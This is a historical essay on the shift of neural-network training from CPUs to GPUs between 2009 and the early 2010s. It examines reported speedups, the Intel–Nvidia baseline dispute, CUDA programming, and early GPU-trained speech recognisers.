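# How fast deep learning moved from CPUs to GPUs, 2009 to 2014

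## Neural networks, CPUs and GPUs around 2009

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights. This process, called training, takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. In 2009 most people who trained networks ran that arithmetic on a CPU, the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, which has a few cores that run varied code quickly. Over the next five years the field moved to the GPU, a processor developed to draw video games, which has hundreds or thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This change in hardware came as neural networks went from a minority interest to the usual method in computer vision, and the two histories are hard to separate.

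### What training computes

The simplest part of a network is the fully connected layer, which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Each output depends on every input. To compute one output, the program multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A deep network stacks several layers, so the outputs of one become the inputs of the next.

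Training repeats three steps, often millions of times, with new examples each time. In the forward pass, the program runs the examples through the layers and compares the network's answers with the right ones. In the backward pass, it starts from the error and works from the last layer to the first, calculating a gradient for each weight, which is an estimate of how the error would change if that weight rose a little. This is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made popular in 1986, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In the weight update, the program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error.

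The smallest model that Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) timed at Stanford, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, had 576 inputs, enough for a picture of 24 by 24 pixels, and 1,024 outputs. A layer of that size has 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 weights, and the forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition for each. The backward pass needs twice as many operations, half to carry the error from the outputs back to the inputs and half to find each weight's gradient, which is the error at its output times the value at its input. Raina and colleagues used batches of 192 examples, so the two passes together take about 679 million operations per batch.

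| Step | Operation | Multiply-and-add steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | inputs × weights | 113,246,208 |
| Backward pass, errors | output errors × weights | 113,246,208 |
| Backward pass, gradients | output errors × inputs | 113,246,208 |
| Weight update | old weight plus a fraction of its gradient | 589,824 |

The update happens once per batch and accounts for less than 0.2% of the roughly 340 million operations. The rest is matrix multiplication. If the 192 examples are the columns of a matrix *X* and the weights form a matrix *W*, the forward pass is the single product *WX*, followed by adding the constants and applying the sigmoid, which take little computation. That product has 1,024 × 192 = 196,608 entries, and no entry depends on any other.

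Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks instead of using backpropagation. These networks learn one layer at a time from unlabeled examples. The training procedure samples a layer's outputs from its inputs, then the inputs from the outputs, and uses the difference to adjust the weights. The procedure looks quite different from backpropagation, but the computation is much the same because they could also write the sampling probabilities and weight updates as matrix operations.

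The other common operation is convolution, the basis of the convolutional network. The program slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums, too, are independent of one another. A filter has few weights, but the program uses each of them at every position. One of the Stanford group's test cases, with 32 images of 128 by 128 pixels and 32 filters of 16 by 16, has 8,192 weights but requires more than three billion multiplications.

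### What a GPU does well, and what it does badly

CPU designers devote much of a chip's area to caches, which keep recent data close at hand, and to control circuits, which let a program branch without losing time. GPU designers cared more about finishing the whole picture on time than about finishing each operation quickly. Owens, Houston and colleagues (2008) explain in *GPU Computing* that human vision works in milliseconds and a processor in nanoseconds, so players don't notice how long a single operation takes. An operation that takes about 20 cycles in a CPU's pipeline may take thousands in a GPU's. The designers accepted this delay because the GPU worked on thousands of other operations at the same time.

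The card in the Stanford experiments, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, had 240 cores in 30 groups of eight. CPUs had two, four or eight cores in August 2008, according to *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, 2008), a tutorial by an Nvidia engineer. Each group of GPU cores shared 16 kilobytes of very fast memory, and all the cores could read the card's own gigabyte of memory at about 100 gigabytes a second if they read neighbouring locations in order. That was several times faster than a CPU could read its main memory. Memory speed matters here because cores sit idle while they wait for data. The sums in the example layer are easy to divide across such a chip, with one group of cores for each example and one thread (a single strand of the program) for each output.

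Spreading the training over several ordinary computers was harder. The usual method gave each machine a share of the examples and combined the results at the end. But the training changed the weights after every small batch, and each change depended on the one before, so the machines would have had to exchange results constantly. Raina and colleagues concluded that they probably had to parallelize the work within each batch. Waiting for faster CPUs would not help much either, because power limits had stalled clock speeds and manufacturers were adding cores instead of making each one faster. Anyone who wanted much more speed would have to write parallel code for CPUs or GPUs.

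At four bytes each, 100 million weights fill 400 megabytes, a large part of the GTX 280's memory. A big training set would not fit beside them, so examples had to come from the host computer over a much slower connection. Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that spent on arithmetic and the rest on transfers in and out. That split cannot be right as it stands. The multiplication needs about two billion operations, and to finish them in a tenth of a millisecond the card would have had to run some 60 times faster than the 330 billion operations a second that Owens and colleagues give for the GeForce 8800 GTX, a card of the previous generation. Perhaps the timer stopped before the GPU had finished. Even so, transfers were slow enough to shape the whole program. The Stanford group kept the weights on the card throughout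 training, sent examples over in large chunks, and copied the weights back only at the end.

Branching was another weakness of GPUs. Threads ran in small groups that moved in step, and when threads in a group took different sides of an "if", the whole group had to go through both sides. GPUs therefore ran a lot of ordinary software poorly. This slowed neural networks very little, because a matrix product contains hardly any branches.

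### Programming a GPU before and after CUDA

Until 2007, researchers who wanted to do arithmetic on a GPU had to express it as drawing a picture. Graphics software had no command for multiplying matrices, only commands for covering part of the screen with shapes, running a small program at every pixel to choose its colour, and looking up colours in a stored image, or texture, such as the brick pattern on a wall in a game. Programmers stored their data as textures, drew a rectangle with one pixel for every number they wanted to compute, and wrote a program that output each number as a pixel's colour. To multiply two matrices, the program for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* looked up row *i* of one texture and column *j* of another and added up the products. The finished picture then served as a texture for the next round of drawing.

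Tramel (2025), who wrote neural-network code for GPUs in those years, recalls in *CUDA Perceptron in 2008* that researchers in scientific computing rendered "bizzaro images" to get their programs to run on them. Owens and colleagues say the first generation of such programs was notable for working at all. Neural networks were among the early uses. Raina and colleagues cite work from 2006 by Chellapilla, Puri and Simard that put convolutional networks on a GPU.

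Nvidia announced CUDA, its system for writing general programs for its GPUs, late in 2006 and released it in 2007. With CUDA, a programmer writes a GPU routine as an ordinary C function and says how many threads should run it. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Nvidia staff, illustrates this with the operation *y* ← *ax* + *y*, in which *x* and *y* are long lists of numbers and *a* is a single number. The C version for a CPU loops through the lists one position at a time. The CUDA version has no loop. Each thread works out its own position from its identification number and does one multiplication and one addition there. The line of arithmetic is the same in both versions, and it is also the weight update of a neural network if *y* holds the weights, *x* the gradients and *a* the step size.

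CUDA still left a good deal of work to the programmer, who had to copy data between the computer's memory and the card's and decide how to divide threads into blocks. Blocks could not send each other messages in the middle of a routine, and a routine could not call itself. Nvidia supplied a ready-made library for matrix products, but fast convolution took more work. Raina and colleagues had each block load a filter into the small shared memory and then read the image column by column, so that the slow reads from the card's main memory always ran in order. Someone who knew neural networks but had never thought about memory layout would have found this a lot of extra work, and the resulting program ran only on Nvidia's cards.

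Few people outside graphics and scientific computing seem to have been eager to switch to GPUs. Understanding AI, drawing on Steven Witt's reporting in the *New Yorker*, says that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Downloads are a crude measure of interest, since one copy can serve a whole laboratory and most users had nothing to do with neural networks, but the decline gives no sign of widespread demand.

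### Neural networks and their software in 2009

Most people who might have used CUDA for neural networks were not working on them. The Understanding AI essay describes a Princeton artificial intelligence course in the autumn of 2008 that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin and have tidier mathematics behind them. Yann LeCun's neural networks were reading cheques for banks by the mid-1990s, but attempts to extend them to larger and more complex images had gone badly. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an account from the Computer History Museum, writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers before 2012 used neural networks.

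*The Hardware Lottery* (2020) attributes much of the late recognition of deep networks to hardware. It treats them as the most striking case of a good idea held back because the common machines of its day suited other work. The shortage of suitable hardware had slowed researchers for decades. One group at Carnegie Mellon trained networks to recognise spoken digits, a small task even then, which needed around 10,000 passes through the data. A typical run took about a week on a Convex C-1, according to *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (2018), an old report that went online long after it was written. To train faster, the group wrote a simulator for GF11, an IBM parallel supercomputer. Other engineers built chips specially for neural networks, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists such attempts from throughout the 1990s, but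 none displaced the CPU. *The Hardware Lottery* attributes this to the cost of developing hardware and the lack of shared software. The GPU largely escaped both problems in the end, because gamers paid for the chip and CUDA gave programmers common software to build on.

Hsu's account shows that neural networks lacked large sets of labelled examples as well as fast hardware. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs that would matter most, appeared only in 2009. The two shortages made each other worse. Raina and colleagues note that simple models beat sophisticated ones in some language tasks only because they were fast enough to learn from far more data. A slow method looks bad if people judge it by what it can learn in a week. The group roughly estimated that recent deep belief networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and it wanted to train networks with 100 million. Training a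 model with tens of millions of weights could take weeks on a single CPU.

The Stanford paper describes the software used in one well-equipped laboratory, though it is hard to say how typical this was. The CPU programs relied on BLAS, a standard set of matrix operations for which specialists supply finely tuned code. The group tried two versions, ATLAS and Goto BLAS, and used Goto BLAS because it was faster. For a second method, sparse coding, the CPU program was optimised code in Matlab, a commercial package in which scientists write matrix formulas much as they would on paper. All of it ran on a dual-core 3.16 gigahertz processor. A GPU therefore had to beat CPU matrix routines that specialists had spent years tuning and that a researcher could call in one line.

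### How long did the move take?

Chellapilla, Puri and Simard put convolutional networks on a GPU in 2006, CUDA came out in 2007, and the Stanford timings appeared in 2009. AlexNet, which was trained on two GPUs and won over much of computer vision, came in 2012. That was six, five or three years later, depending on which of the earlier dates is taken as the start, and most of the field had still not moved to GPUs.

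The disagreement is partly about when to start measuring. A proven speedup can mean a timing, such as the Stanford group's, or one of two things that came later: a better result than any known before, or a win in a public contest that the field cares about. The end point, near-universal adoption, will mean use by at least 90% of some population, and the choice of population matters a great deal. In 2009 hardly anyone in computer vision trained neural networks, so a count of GPU users among all vision researchers would mostly record the spread of neural networks. This is joint adoption, in which two things spread together. The GPU may have taken over much sooner among the few people who already trained networks.

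Another factor was lock-in, where the money and effort needed to switch keep people on their current hardware even though better hardware exists. A researcher in 2009 with a working Goto BLAS program would have had to buy a card, learn CUDA and rewrite the code, possibly for a method that most colleagues thought outdated. Whether staying with the CPU was inertia or good sense depends on how much faster the GPU was.

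## What a speedup is, and how large the GPU's was

A speedup is the time a task takes on the CPU divided by the time it takes on the GPU. If a training run takes ten days on the CPU and one day on the GPU, the speedup is ten, usually written 10x. A slower CPU program raises the speedup, just as a faster GPU program does. The CPU program and the machine it runs on are called the baseline, and researchers chose very different ones. Some used only one core of a four-core chip, and some wrote plain C without the CPU's vector instructions, which do the same arithmetic on four numbers at once.

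*Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro et al., 2008) describes a GPU program that classifies new examples with a support vector machine. The program ran 81 to 138 times faster than LibSVM, an existing CPU package, but only 5 to 24 times faster than a CPU program that Catanzaro and colleagues wrote themselves. The GPU program was the same in both comparisons, so the 138x figure partly reflects how slow LibSVM was.

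The right baseline depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know which chip is better should compare the best available program for each. A researcher deciding whether to buy a graphics card should compare the GPU program with the CPU program they would otherwise use, which might be much slower than the best one.

### Timings before CUDA

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, reported a 20-fold speedup on ATI's Radeon 9700 Pro. For each pixel in a picture, their network used grey values from an 11-by-11-pixel window to decide whether the pixel was part of a piece of text. Oh and Jung timed only the running of the trained network, not its training. They collected many windows into one matrix so that the card could do one large multiplication instead of thousands of small ones.

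The CPU took 11.743 units of time, presumably seconds. The GPU took 0.030 for the matrix multiplication, 0.031 for the sigmoid and 0.469 to store the numbers as textures. The total was 0.53, a speedup of 22x. Storing the textures took nearly nine tenths of the GPU's time, and without that step the speedup would have been about 190x. Oh and Jung do not say which CPU they used or how they programmed it, so the quality of the baseline can't be judged.

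At Microsoft Research, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, used a GPU to both train and run a neural network. They wanted to speed up training for handwriting recognition, which took one to three weeks depending on the language. Their test network had two fully connected layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits, updating its weights after each image. On a 3 GHz Pentium 4 CPU, they timed the training with their own code, which used vector instructions, and then with Intel's Math Kernel Library (MKL), a commercial package that includes BLAS. The last column below divides the GPU's speedup by MKL's.

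| Hidden units | Own CPU code, updates per second | MKL over own code | GeForce 6800 Ultra over own code | GeForce over MKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1x | 1.3x | 0.6x |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2x | 2.3x | 1.0x |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2x | 3.3x | 1.5x |

Steinkraus and colleagues summarise their result as a speedup of over 3x. Compared with MKL, the GPU was about 1.5 times as fast on the largest network and slower on the smallest. The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the opposite direction from the forward pass, which made the plain CPU code jump around in memory. MKL was faster because it worked through the matrix in small blocks that fitted in the cache. The group could not tune the GPU program in the same way because neither Nvidia nor ATI had published how the caches on their cards worked, so the GPU figures may also be too low.

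An ATI card, the Radeon X800, trained the largest network seven times faster than the plain CPU code, but the finished network made about twice as many errors. The card calculated with 24 bits per number instead of 32. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and some of them were lost to rounding. The card's 24 bits were enough for running a network that was already trained.

*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) shows the same pattern for convolutional networks. The paper turns convolution into a matrix product by treating each image patch under the filter as one row of a matrix. This let the CPU use BLAS, which made character-recognition networks run 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. The GPU program gave a speedup of 3.1 to 4.1 times over the same baseline. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high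 ends do too, the GPU was about 1.3 times as fast as the CPU with BLAS. It was at most 1.7 times as fast.

Early GPU training was perhaps a third to a half faster than training on a CPU with a good library. A run that took three weeks on the CPU would have taken two on the GPU. To get this speedup, Steinkraus and colleagues had to write about twenty small graphics programs.

### The timings of 2009

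Reported speedups jumped after CUDA. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (December 2009), Scherer and Behnke reported speeding up the training of convolutional networks by 95x to 115x. One of their largest networks took in four 512 by 512 pixel images at once and had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. A training pass took 34.1 milliseconds per example on a GeForce GTX 285 GPU and 3,751.8 milliseconds on a Core i7 940 CPU, a speedup of 110x.

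They worked hard to optimise the GPU program. Each group of cores handled one training example and kept a moving strip of the image in its 16 kilobytes of shared memory, so that the program used every pixel 128 times before it had to load another. For the CPU they wrote an equivalent single-threaded program and left the optimising to the compiler. Using all four cores of the Core i7 940 would probably have cut the speedup from 110x to around 30x, and hand-written vector code would have cut it further.

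Raina and colleagues at Stanford used a much better baseline, running Goto BLAS on both cores of their CPU. Their GPU times include all data copying. Both learning methods they tested on the GTX 280 kept the weights on the card and divided the work within each small batch.

For the deep belief networks, the group measured how long single layers of four sizes took to learn from a million image patches. The times and speedups below are theirs. The last two columns are calculated from their times.

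| Inputs × outputs | Weights | Dual-core CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds | Speedup | CPU, billion operations a second | GPU, billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9x | 12 | 153 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2x | 14 | 228 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0x | 3.9 | 268 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6x | 3.6 | 261 |

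The rates come from counting operations. In each round of training, the program computes the outputs from the inputs, the inputs from the outputs, and the outputs again. It then multiplies inputs by outputs twice, once for the real data and once for the sampled data, to work out the weight changes. Each of these five matrix products takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per example, so a round takes ten operations per weight per example. The largest network has 45.1 million weights, so a million examples take about 451 trillion operations. The CPU took 125,381 seconds, or 3.6 billion operations a second.

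This count leaves out the sigmoid, the random sampling and the final update of the weights, which are all small. It also assumes that both programs did the same five products. If the true number were eight or twelve operations per weight, the CPU and GPU columns would change by the same proportion, and the comparison between rows would still hold.

Between the second row and the fourth, the speedup rose from 16x to 73x, mainly because the CPU program became almost four times slower, while the GPU got only about 15% faster. Raina and colleagues attribute the increase to the GPU, writing that larger matrices give the card more blocks to work on while others wait for memory. That effect is visible in the GPU column among the smaller networks, but it accounts for very little of the jump. If the CPU had kept up its 14 billion operations a second on the largest network, it would have finished in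 about nine hours instead of 35, and the speedup would have been 19x.

It is not clear why the CPU slowed down. The weights of the largest network take up 180 megabytes, far more than a CPU cache of the time could hold, but BLAS libraries split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. Oddly, using the second core cut the time by only 12% and 18% on the two small networks but by nearly half on the two large ones. A chip with two cores at 3.16 GHz, each able to do eight operations per clock cycle, has a theoretical peak of about 50 billion operations a second. The CPU program reached 28% of this at its best and 7% on the largest network. Something other than the matrix multiplication itself seems to have slowed the program.

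The group's second test supports this reading. Its networks divided the image into overlapping patches of 24 by 24 pixels, spaced eight pixels apart, and connected each patch to its own 192 outputs instead of connecting every input to every output. The two networks had 28 and 54 million weights, about as many as the large ones in the table, but the program handled them as hundreds of small matrices. The speedups were 9.4x and 10.1x. By the same count of operations, the CPU ran at 8 to 9 billion a second, more than twice its speed on the largest fully connected network, while the GPU dropped to about 83 billion. So the CPU could handle tens of millions of weights when they were split into small matrices.

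The paper also claims that the GPU cut the training of one such network, with four layers and about 100 million weights, from several weeks to around a day. At a speedup of 10x, one day on the GPU corresponds to ten days on the CPU, so "several weeks" looks a little high.

The third test used sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, such as pen strokes, from a large set. The slow part is finding how much of each block an image needs. Raina and colleagues designed a new procedure for the GPU. If all the other amounts stay fixed, a short formula gives the best amount of one block, so each thread can calculate one amount. Each new value is calculated as if the others stayed fixed, so the program can't simply adopt them all at once. Instead, it moves the amounts toward their new values, trying several step sizes and taking the largest one that reduces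 the error.

With 5,000 image patches and a stock of 1,024 blocks, the GPU took 37 seconds and the dual-core CPU 191 seconds when each patch used about 3% of the blocks, a speedup of 5.2x. When each patch used 10%, the GPU took 56 seconds and the CPU 854, a speedup of 15.3x. The CPU ran optimised Matlab code for an older algorithm, so the comparison changes both the algorithm and the processor, and some of the gain might have been possible on a CPU.

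The paper's largest speedup is for convolution alone, where the GPU was over 100 times faster than both a C program and a Matlab program that used a different method, the Fourier transform. The group does not say how well it had tuned the C program. The tuning matters because a team at Intel soon measured convolution on the same model of card and got a very different result.

### The dispute over baselines

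In June 2010, twelve Intel engineers presented *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), which compared the GTX 280 GPU with Intel's Core i7-960, a CPU with four cores at 3.2 GHz. They picked 14 routines with plenty of parallel work, from sorting to pricing financial options, and tuned the code for both chips or took the best they could find. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. It was almost 15 times faster on one routine, which detects collisions between objects, and slower than the CPU on two others.

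The engineers did not test neural networks, but three of the routines they tested are the basic operations of training one. The ratios here are calculated from their measurements.

| Operation | Use in a neural network | Core i7-960 | GTX 280 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Fully connected layers | 94 billion operations/s | 364 billion operations/s | 3.9x |
| Convolution | Convolutional layers | 1,250 million pixels/s | 3,500 million pixels/s | 2.8x |
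| *y* ← *ax* + *y* | Weight update | 16.8 gigabytes/s | 88.8 gigabytes/s | 5.3x |

The last of these operations does almost no arithmetic on each number it loads, so its speed is limited by how fast the processor can read memory. The GTX 280 could read its memory 4.7 times as fast as the CPU could read its own. Matrix multiplication and convolution depend more on arithmetic speed.

Lee and colleagues at Intel give two reasons why earlier researchers had found much larger gaps. Some had compared a powerful GPU with a weak CPU, such as a laptop chip, and many had tuned the GPU code but not the CPU code. One team had claimed a speedup of 114x for a fluid simulation. The gap shrank to 5x after Lee and colleagues spread the CPU program over all cores, used vector instructions and rearranged the data in memory. Threads alone made most of the routines three to four times faster on the four-core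 chip.

In their measurements, the Core i7-960 reached 92% of its theoretical peak in matrix multiplication. At the same efficiency, the Stanford CPU would have reached about 46 billion operations a second, which suggests the GPU would have been six to eight times faster on the largest network instead of 73 times. A whole training program runs somewhat less efficiently than matrix multiplication alone on both processors, and the upper end of the estimate allows for this.

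The Intel engineers had an obvious interest in the result, and replies came quickly. *GPU Computing II* (Feldman, 2010), a column in the supercomputing magazine HPCwire, reports that Andy Keane of Nvidia was delighted that a competitor had announced at a major conference that Nvidia's chip was "only" up to 14 times faster. He complained that Intel had used a GPU from the previous generation, doubted that the engineers had tuned the GPU code properly, and listed ten real programs whose users had recorded speedups of 100x or more.

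The complaint about the old GPU is fair, because the GTX 280 came out in June 2008 and the Intel chip was recent. The complaint about tuning is weaker for neural networks, because Lee and colleagues used Nvidia's own library for matrix multiplication on the GPU. The ten programs are weak evidence, since each speedup was measured against whatever CPU program the user had before, and Intel had questioned that kind of baseline. According to Feldman, Nvidia freely admitted that not every program would run a hundred times faster.

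*Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, a post by the blogger mrb, points out that the Intel engineers counted theoretical peaks differently for the two chips. Their 102 billion operations a second for the CPU counts both a multiplication and an addition in each cycle, while their 311 billion for the GTX 280 counts only one or the other. Counting both gives the GPU 622 billion. This correction does not change the 2.5x average, which came from timing programs. The post's more important point is about cost. The Radeon HD 5870, an AMD card, cost about $390 when the Core i7-960 cost $570, and its theoretical peak was more than four times that of the GTX 280. mrb concludes that a modern GPU offered at least 16 times the CPU's performance per dollar, but he assumes that all 14 routines would have run as efficiently on the AMD card as on Nvidia's, and he ran none of them.

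Feldman also describes a Georgia Tech study, partly funded by Intel, in which a GPU only matched one or two quad-core CPUs. The group chose somewhat irregular calculations, such as solving equations with matrices that are mostly zeros, because it wanted cases less convenient than dense matrix multiplication. That multiplication made up most of the computation in a neural network of 2010.

The best evidence on neural networks themselves came from Google. In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao (2011) took a speech-recognition network with about 29 million weights and measured how long it needed to process one second of speech, divided into 100 short frames. They wrote a series of increasingly fast CPU programs for an Intel Xeon and compared them with a GPU program on Nvidia's Tesla C2070, a newer-generation card. The GPU took 0.49 seconds when it processed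 one frame at a time and 0.02 seconds when it processed 128 together. Dividing the CPU times by these two GPU times gives a wide range of speedups.

| CPU program | CPU time, seconds | Speedup, GPU with single frames | Speedup, GPU with batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floating-point code | 3.89 | 7.9x | 195x |
| Floating-point code with vector instructions | 1.36 | 2.8x | 68x |
| 8-bit integers with newer vector instructions | 0.47 | 0.96x | 24x |
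| The same in batches of 8 | 0.36 | 0.7x | 18x |

With the same network and graphics card, the speedup can be anything from below 1x to nearly 200x. Vanhoucke and colleagues stress that the GPU's advantage can become negligible when a speech recogniser has to answer too quickly to collect a large batch. They agree that the advantage is very large for work that can wait.

Training doesn't need immediate results, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. The choice of row is less clear. Switching to 8-bit numbers did not harm the finished speech recogniser, which got 14.8% of words wrong compared with 14.9% before. Training is more sensitive to low precision, as Steinkraus and colleagues found with their 24-bit card. The Google researchers write that their techniques extend readily to training but give no timings for it. That leaves the 68x row, which uses ordinary floating-point numbers.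 The researchers say the test ran on "a single CPU" of a quad-core machine. Its speed, which works out to about 4 billion operations a second, suggests that they used just one core. If so, using all four cores would reduce 68x to about 17x, and the 18x in the bottom row to between 4x and 5x.

The argument resumed in 2014, in the comments under Nvidia's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library*, a post announcing a new library of GPU routines for neural networks. A commenter pointed to a CPU-optimised version of Caffe, a popular framework for training convolutional networks. On two Xeon E5-2680 processors, the commenter wrote, it trained on ImageNet less than two times slower than Caffe on a Tesla K40 card, "not 11x!" The claim is a single sentence without timings, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Intel's measurements. If one of the two processors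 alone would have taken twice as long, the GPU was less than four times faster than one CPU. The GPU version used Nvidia's older matrix library, so the comparison leaves out any speedup from cuDNN.

The fast CPU version was a separate branch of Caffe, which users had to know about and install. For those who did not, the GPU's speedup might have been closer to 11x.

### How large the advantage was

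From 2009 to 2011, a GPU trained neural networks roughly three to eight times faster than a CPU of about the same date when both ran good code. The lower end comes from measurements of convolution and matrix multiplication by Intel, a CPU maker, on a slightly old GPU. The upper end is the estimate for the Stanford machine, which had only two cores. Google's floating-point timings suggest a higher figure, perhaps 17x, but this depends on a guess about the number of cores and assumes that the CPU code would have sped up perfectly across all of them.

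Few researchers had code as good as Intel's. In 2009, a researcher who sensibly called a well-tuned BLAS library from an ordinary training program on a dual-core desktop could expect a GPU to be about 10x to 20x faster. The Stanford tests with small matrices or modest networks gave speedups between 9x and 16x, and the large ones gave 19x if the CPU's unexplained slowdown is excluded. The 10x to 20x range is the better guide to adoption, because it is what a researcher would have noticed after switching. Speedups of 70x or more occurred only when the CPU program ran badly or used one core. Such programs were common, and people who replaced them with GPU code did save that much time, but they could have saved a good part of it by improving the CPU program.

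Tramel contrasts the "mere 3x" of 2006 with the 70x of 2009 and suspects that CUDA and better cards made the difference. Measured against a tuned library in both years, the speedup rose from about 1.3x to somewhere between 10x and 20x, which is still a big improvement in three years. This comparison also helps to date the first kind of proven speedup, the timing. In 2004 Oh and Jung reported a large speedup, but the baseline was unknown and they did no training on the GPU. In 2005 and 2006 the gain over a good CPU library was too small to justify rewriting a program. The Stanford paper of 2009 is the earliest of these to show a large gain in training over a strong baseline, even if its reported speedup is reduced generously. At 10x, the handwriting recogniser that took Microsoft's researchers three weeks would have taken about two days.

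## From faster training to better results, 2009 to mid-2012

The Stanford timings of 2009 were useful to people who already trained neural networks. A speech researcher with a good conventional recogniser had no reason to care that a GPU could train a network in a tenth of the time if the network made more mistakes. To persuade other researchers, GPU users had to show better results, and between 2009 and mid-2012 a few groups in Canada, the United States, China and Switzerland did.

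### Three levels of proof

Timings show that a GPU finishes the same training sooner than a good CPU program, but they don't show whether the trained network is useful.

A better result is a lower error than any previously published on a test the field already uses. It counts in favour of the GPU only if the same network would have taken impractically long to train on a CPU; otherwise the credit belongs to the network. Published tests are also imperfect evidence because researchers have the answers and can try many variants before reporting one.

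A win in a public contest removes most of that weakness. The organisers set a deadline and keep the test answers secret, and rival groups have good reason to submit their best work. The field must also care about the contest, or the win will not persuade researchers who did not take part.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers in 2009 combined two models. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a chain of short states, each part of a phone (a basic speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun"). A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each 25-millisecond slice of sound fitted each state. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a neural network.

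In a 2009 workshop paper, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tried this on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences. Their network took 11 successive slices as input and estimated which of 183 states the middle one belonged to. They trained it one layer at a time without labels, as the Stanford group had trained its deep belief networks, and then used backpropagation on the labelled recordings. The best network got 23.0% of phones wrong on the 24 test speakers, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. The gain was small, but every network with four or more layers had an error rate between 23% and 24%, so it did not depend on a single network.

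The group used one GPU of a Tesla S1070, a unit that Nvidia sold for scientific computing. A pass through the training data took about five minutes in the layer-by-layer stage and 13 minutes with backpropagation. The paper has no CPU timing, but at the 10x to 20x speedup a researcher could expect in 2009, a 13-minute pass would have taken two to four hours on a CPU. A patient researcher could have trained one such network that way, but comparing many depths and layer sizes would have been much harder. Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues cut the error to 20.5% in a follow-up paper, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010).

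Hinton is also said to have urged researchers at a 2009 conference to buy GPUs. Without a record from the time, the story does not count as evidence, and even a record would not show how many people took his advice. There is stronger evidence that his own group used GPUs. Hsu writes that Hinton's students were starting to use them for both speech and images by the late 2000s, and the TIMIT paper names the hardware.

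George Dahl, one of those students, took the method to Microsoft Research as an intern. Dahl, Yu and colleagues tested it on real spoken queries to Microsoft's mobile search service and reported the results in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), which they submitted in September 2010. With 24 hours of training speech, the network recognised 69.6% of test sentences correctly, compared with 63.8% for a carefully trained conventional system, so it made about a sixth fewer errors.

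Some of that gain came from changing what the networks predicted, not from hardware. Conventional recognisers already used senones, which are parts of speech sounds, distinguished by the neighbouring sounds, with similar cases grouped together. Earlier neural networks had mostly predicted simpler units. When Dahl and colleagues switched a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) to senones, its accuracy on their tuning data rose from 59.3% to 68.1%, above the conventional system's 65.5%. Adding four more hidden layers raised it to 70.3%. GPUs contributed most to that last step, because the deeper networks needed far more arithmetic.

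Training the best system took about four days on a Tesla C1060, a card with 240 cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. Dahl and colleagues put the speedup over their CPU at about 30x and the CPU time at about three months. Both figures are rough, since 30 times four days is four months, and they don't describe how well the CPU program was tuned. If the speedup was only 10x to 20x, the CPU would still have needed six to eleven weeks.

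Four days was slow by the standards of the field. A group could spread the training of a conventional model over a cluster of ordinary computers, which was hard to do with a neural network, and Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that theirs took considerably more computation to train. Speech groups that adopted GPUs were therefore accepting longer training in return for fewer errors. The speedup over CPU training helped them only because it made an otherwise impractical method usable, though still slow. The finished product didn't need a GPU, because the trained five-layer network could process a second of speech on a CPU in 0.67 seconds, not much longer than the conventional system's 0.54.

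In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained networks with up to nine hidden layers on more than 300 hours of speech. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. On four other tests whose speech was less like the training data, the cut was 22% to 28%.

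In *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Eversole and colleagues report that training a deep neural network on 2,000 hours of speech took 59 days on one GPU. Dahl and colleagues had guessed 50. The network got 14.4% of words wrong, against 19.6% for a strong conventional system. On a CPU ten to twenty times slower, the same training would have lasted between a year and a half and three years, so in this case the better result depended on the GPU. With four GPUs in one machine, Chen and colleagues trained 3.3 times faster without losing accuracy.

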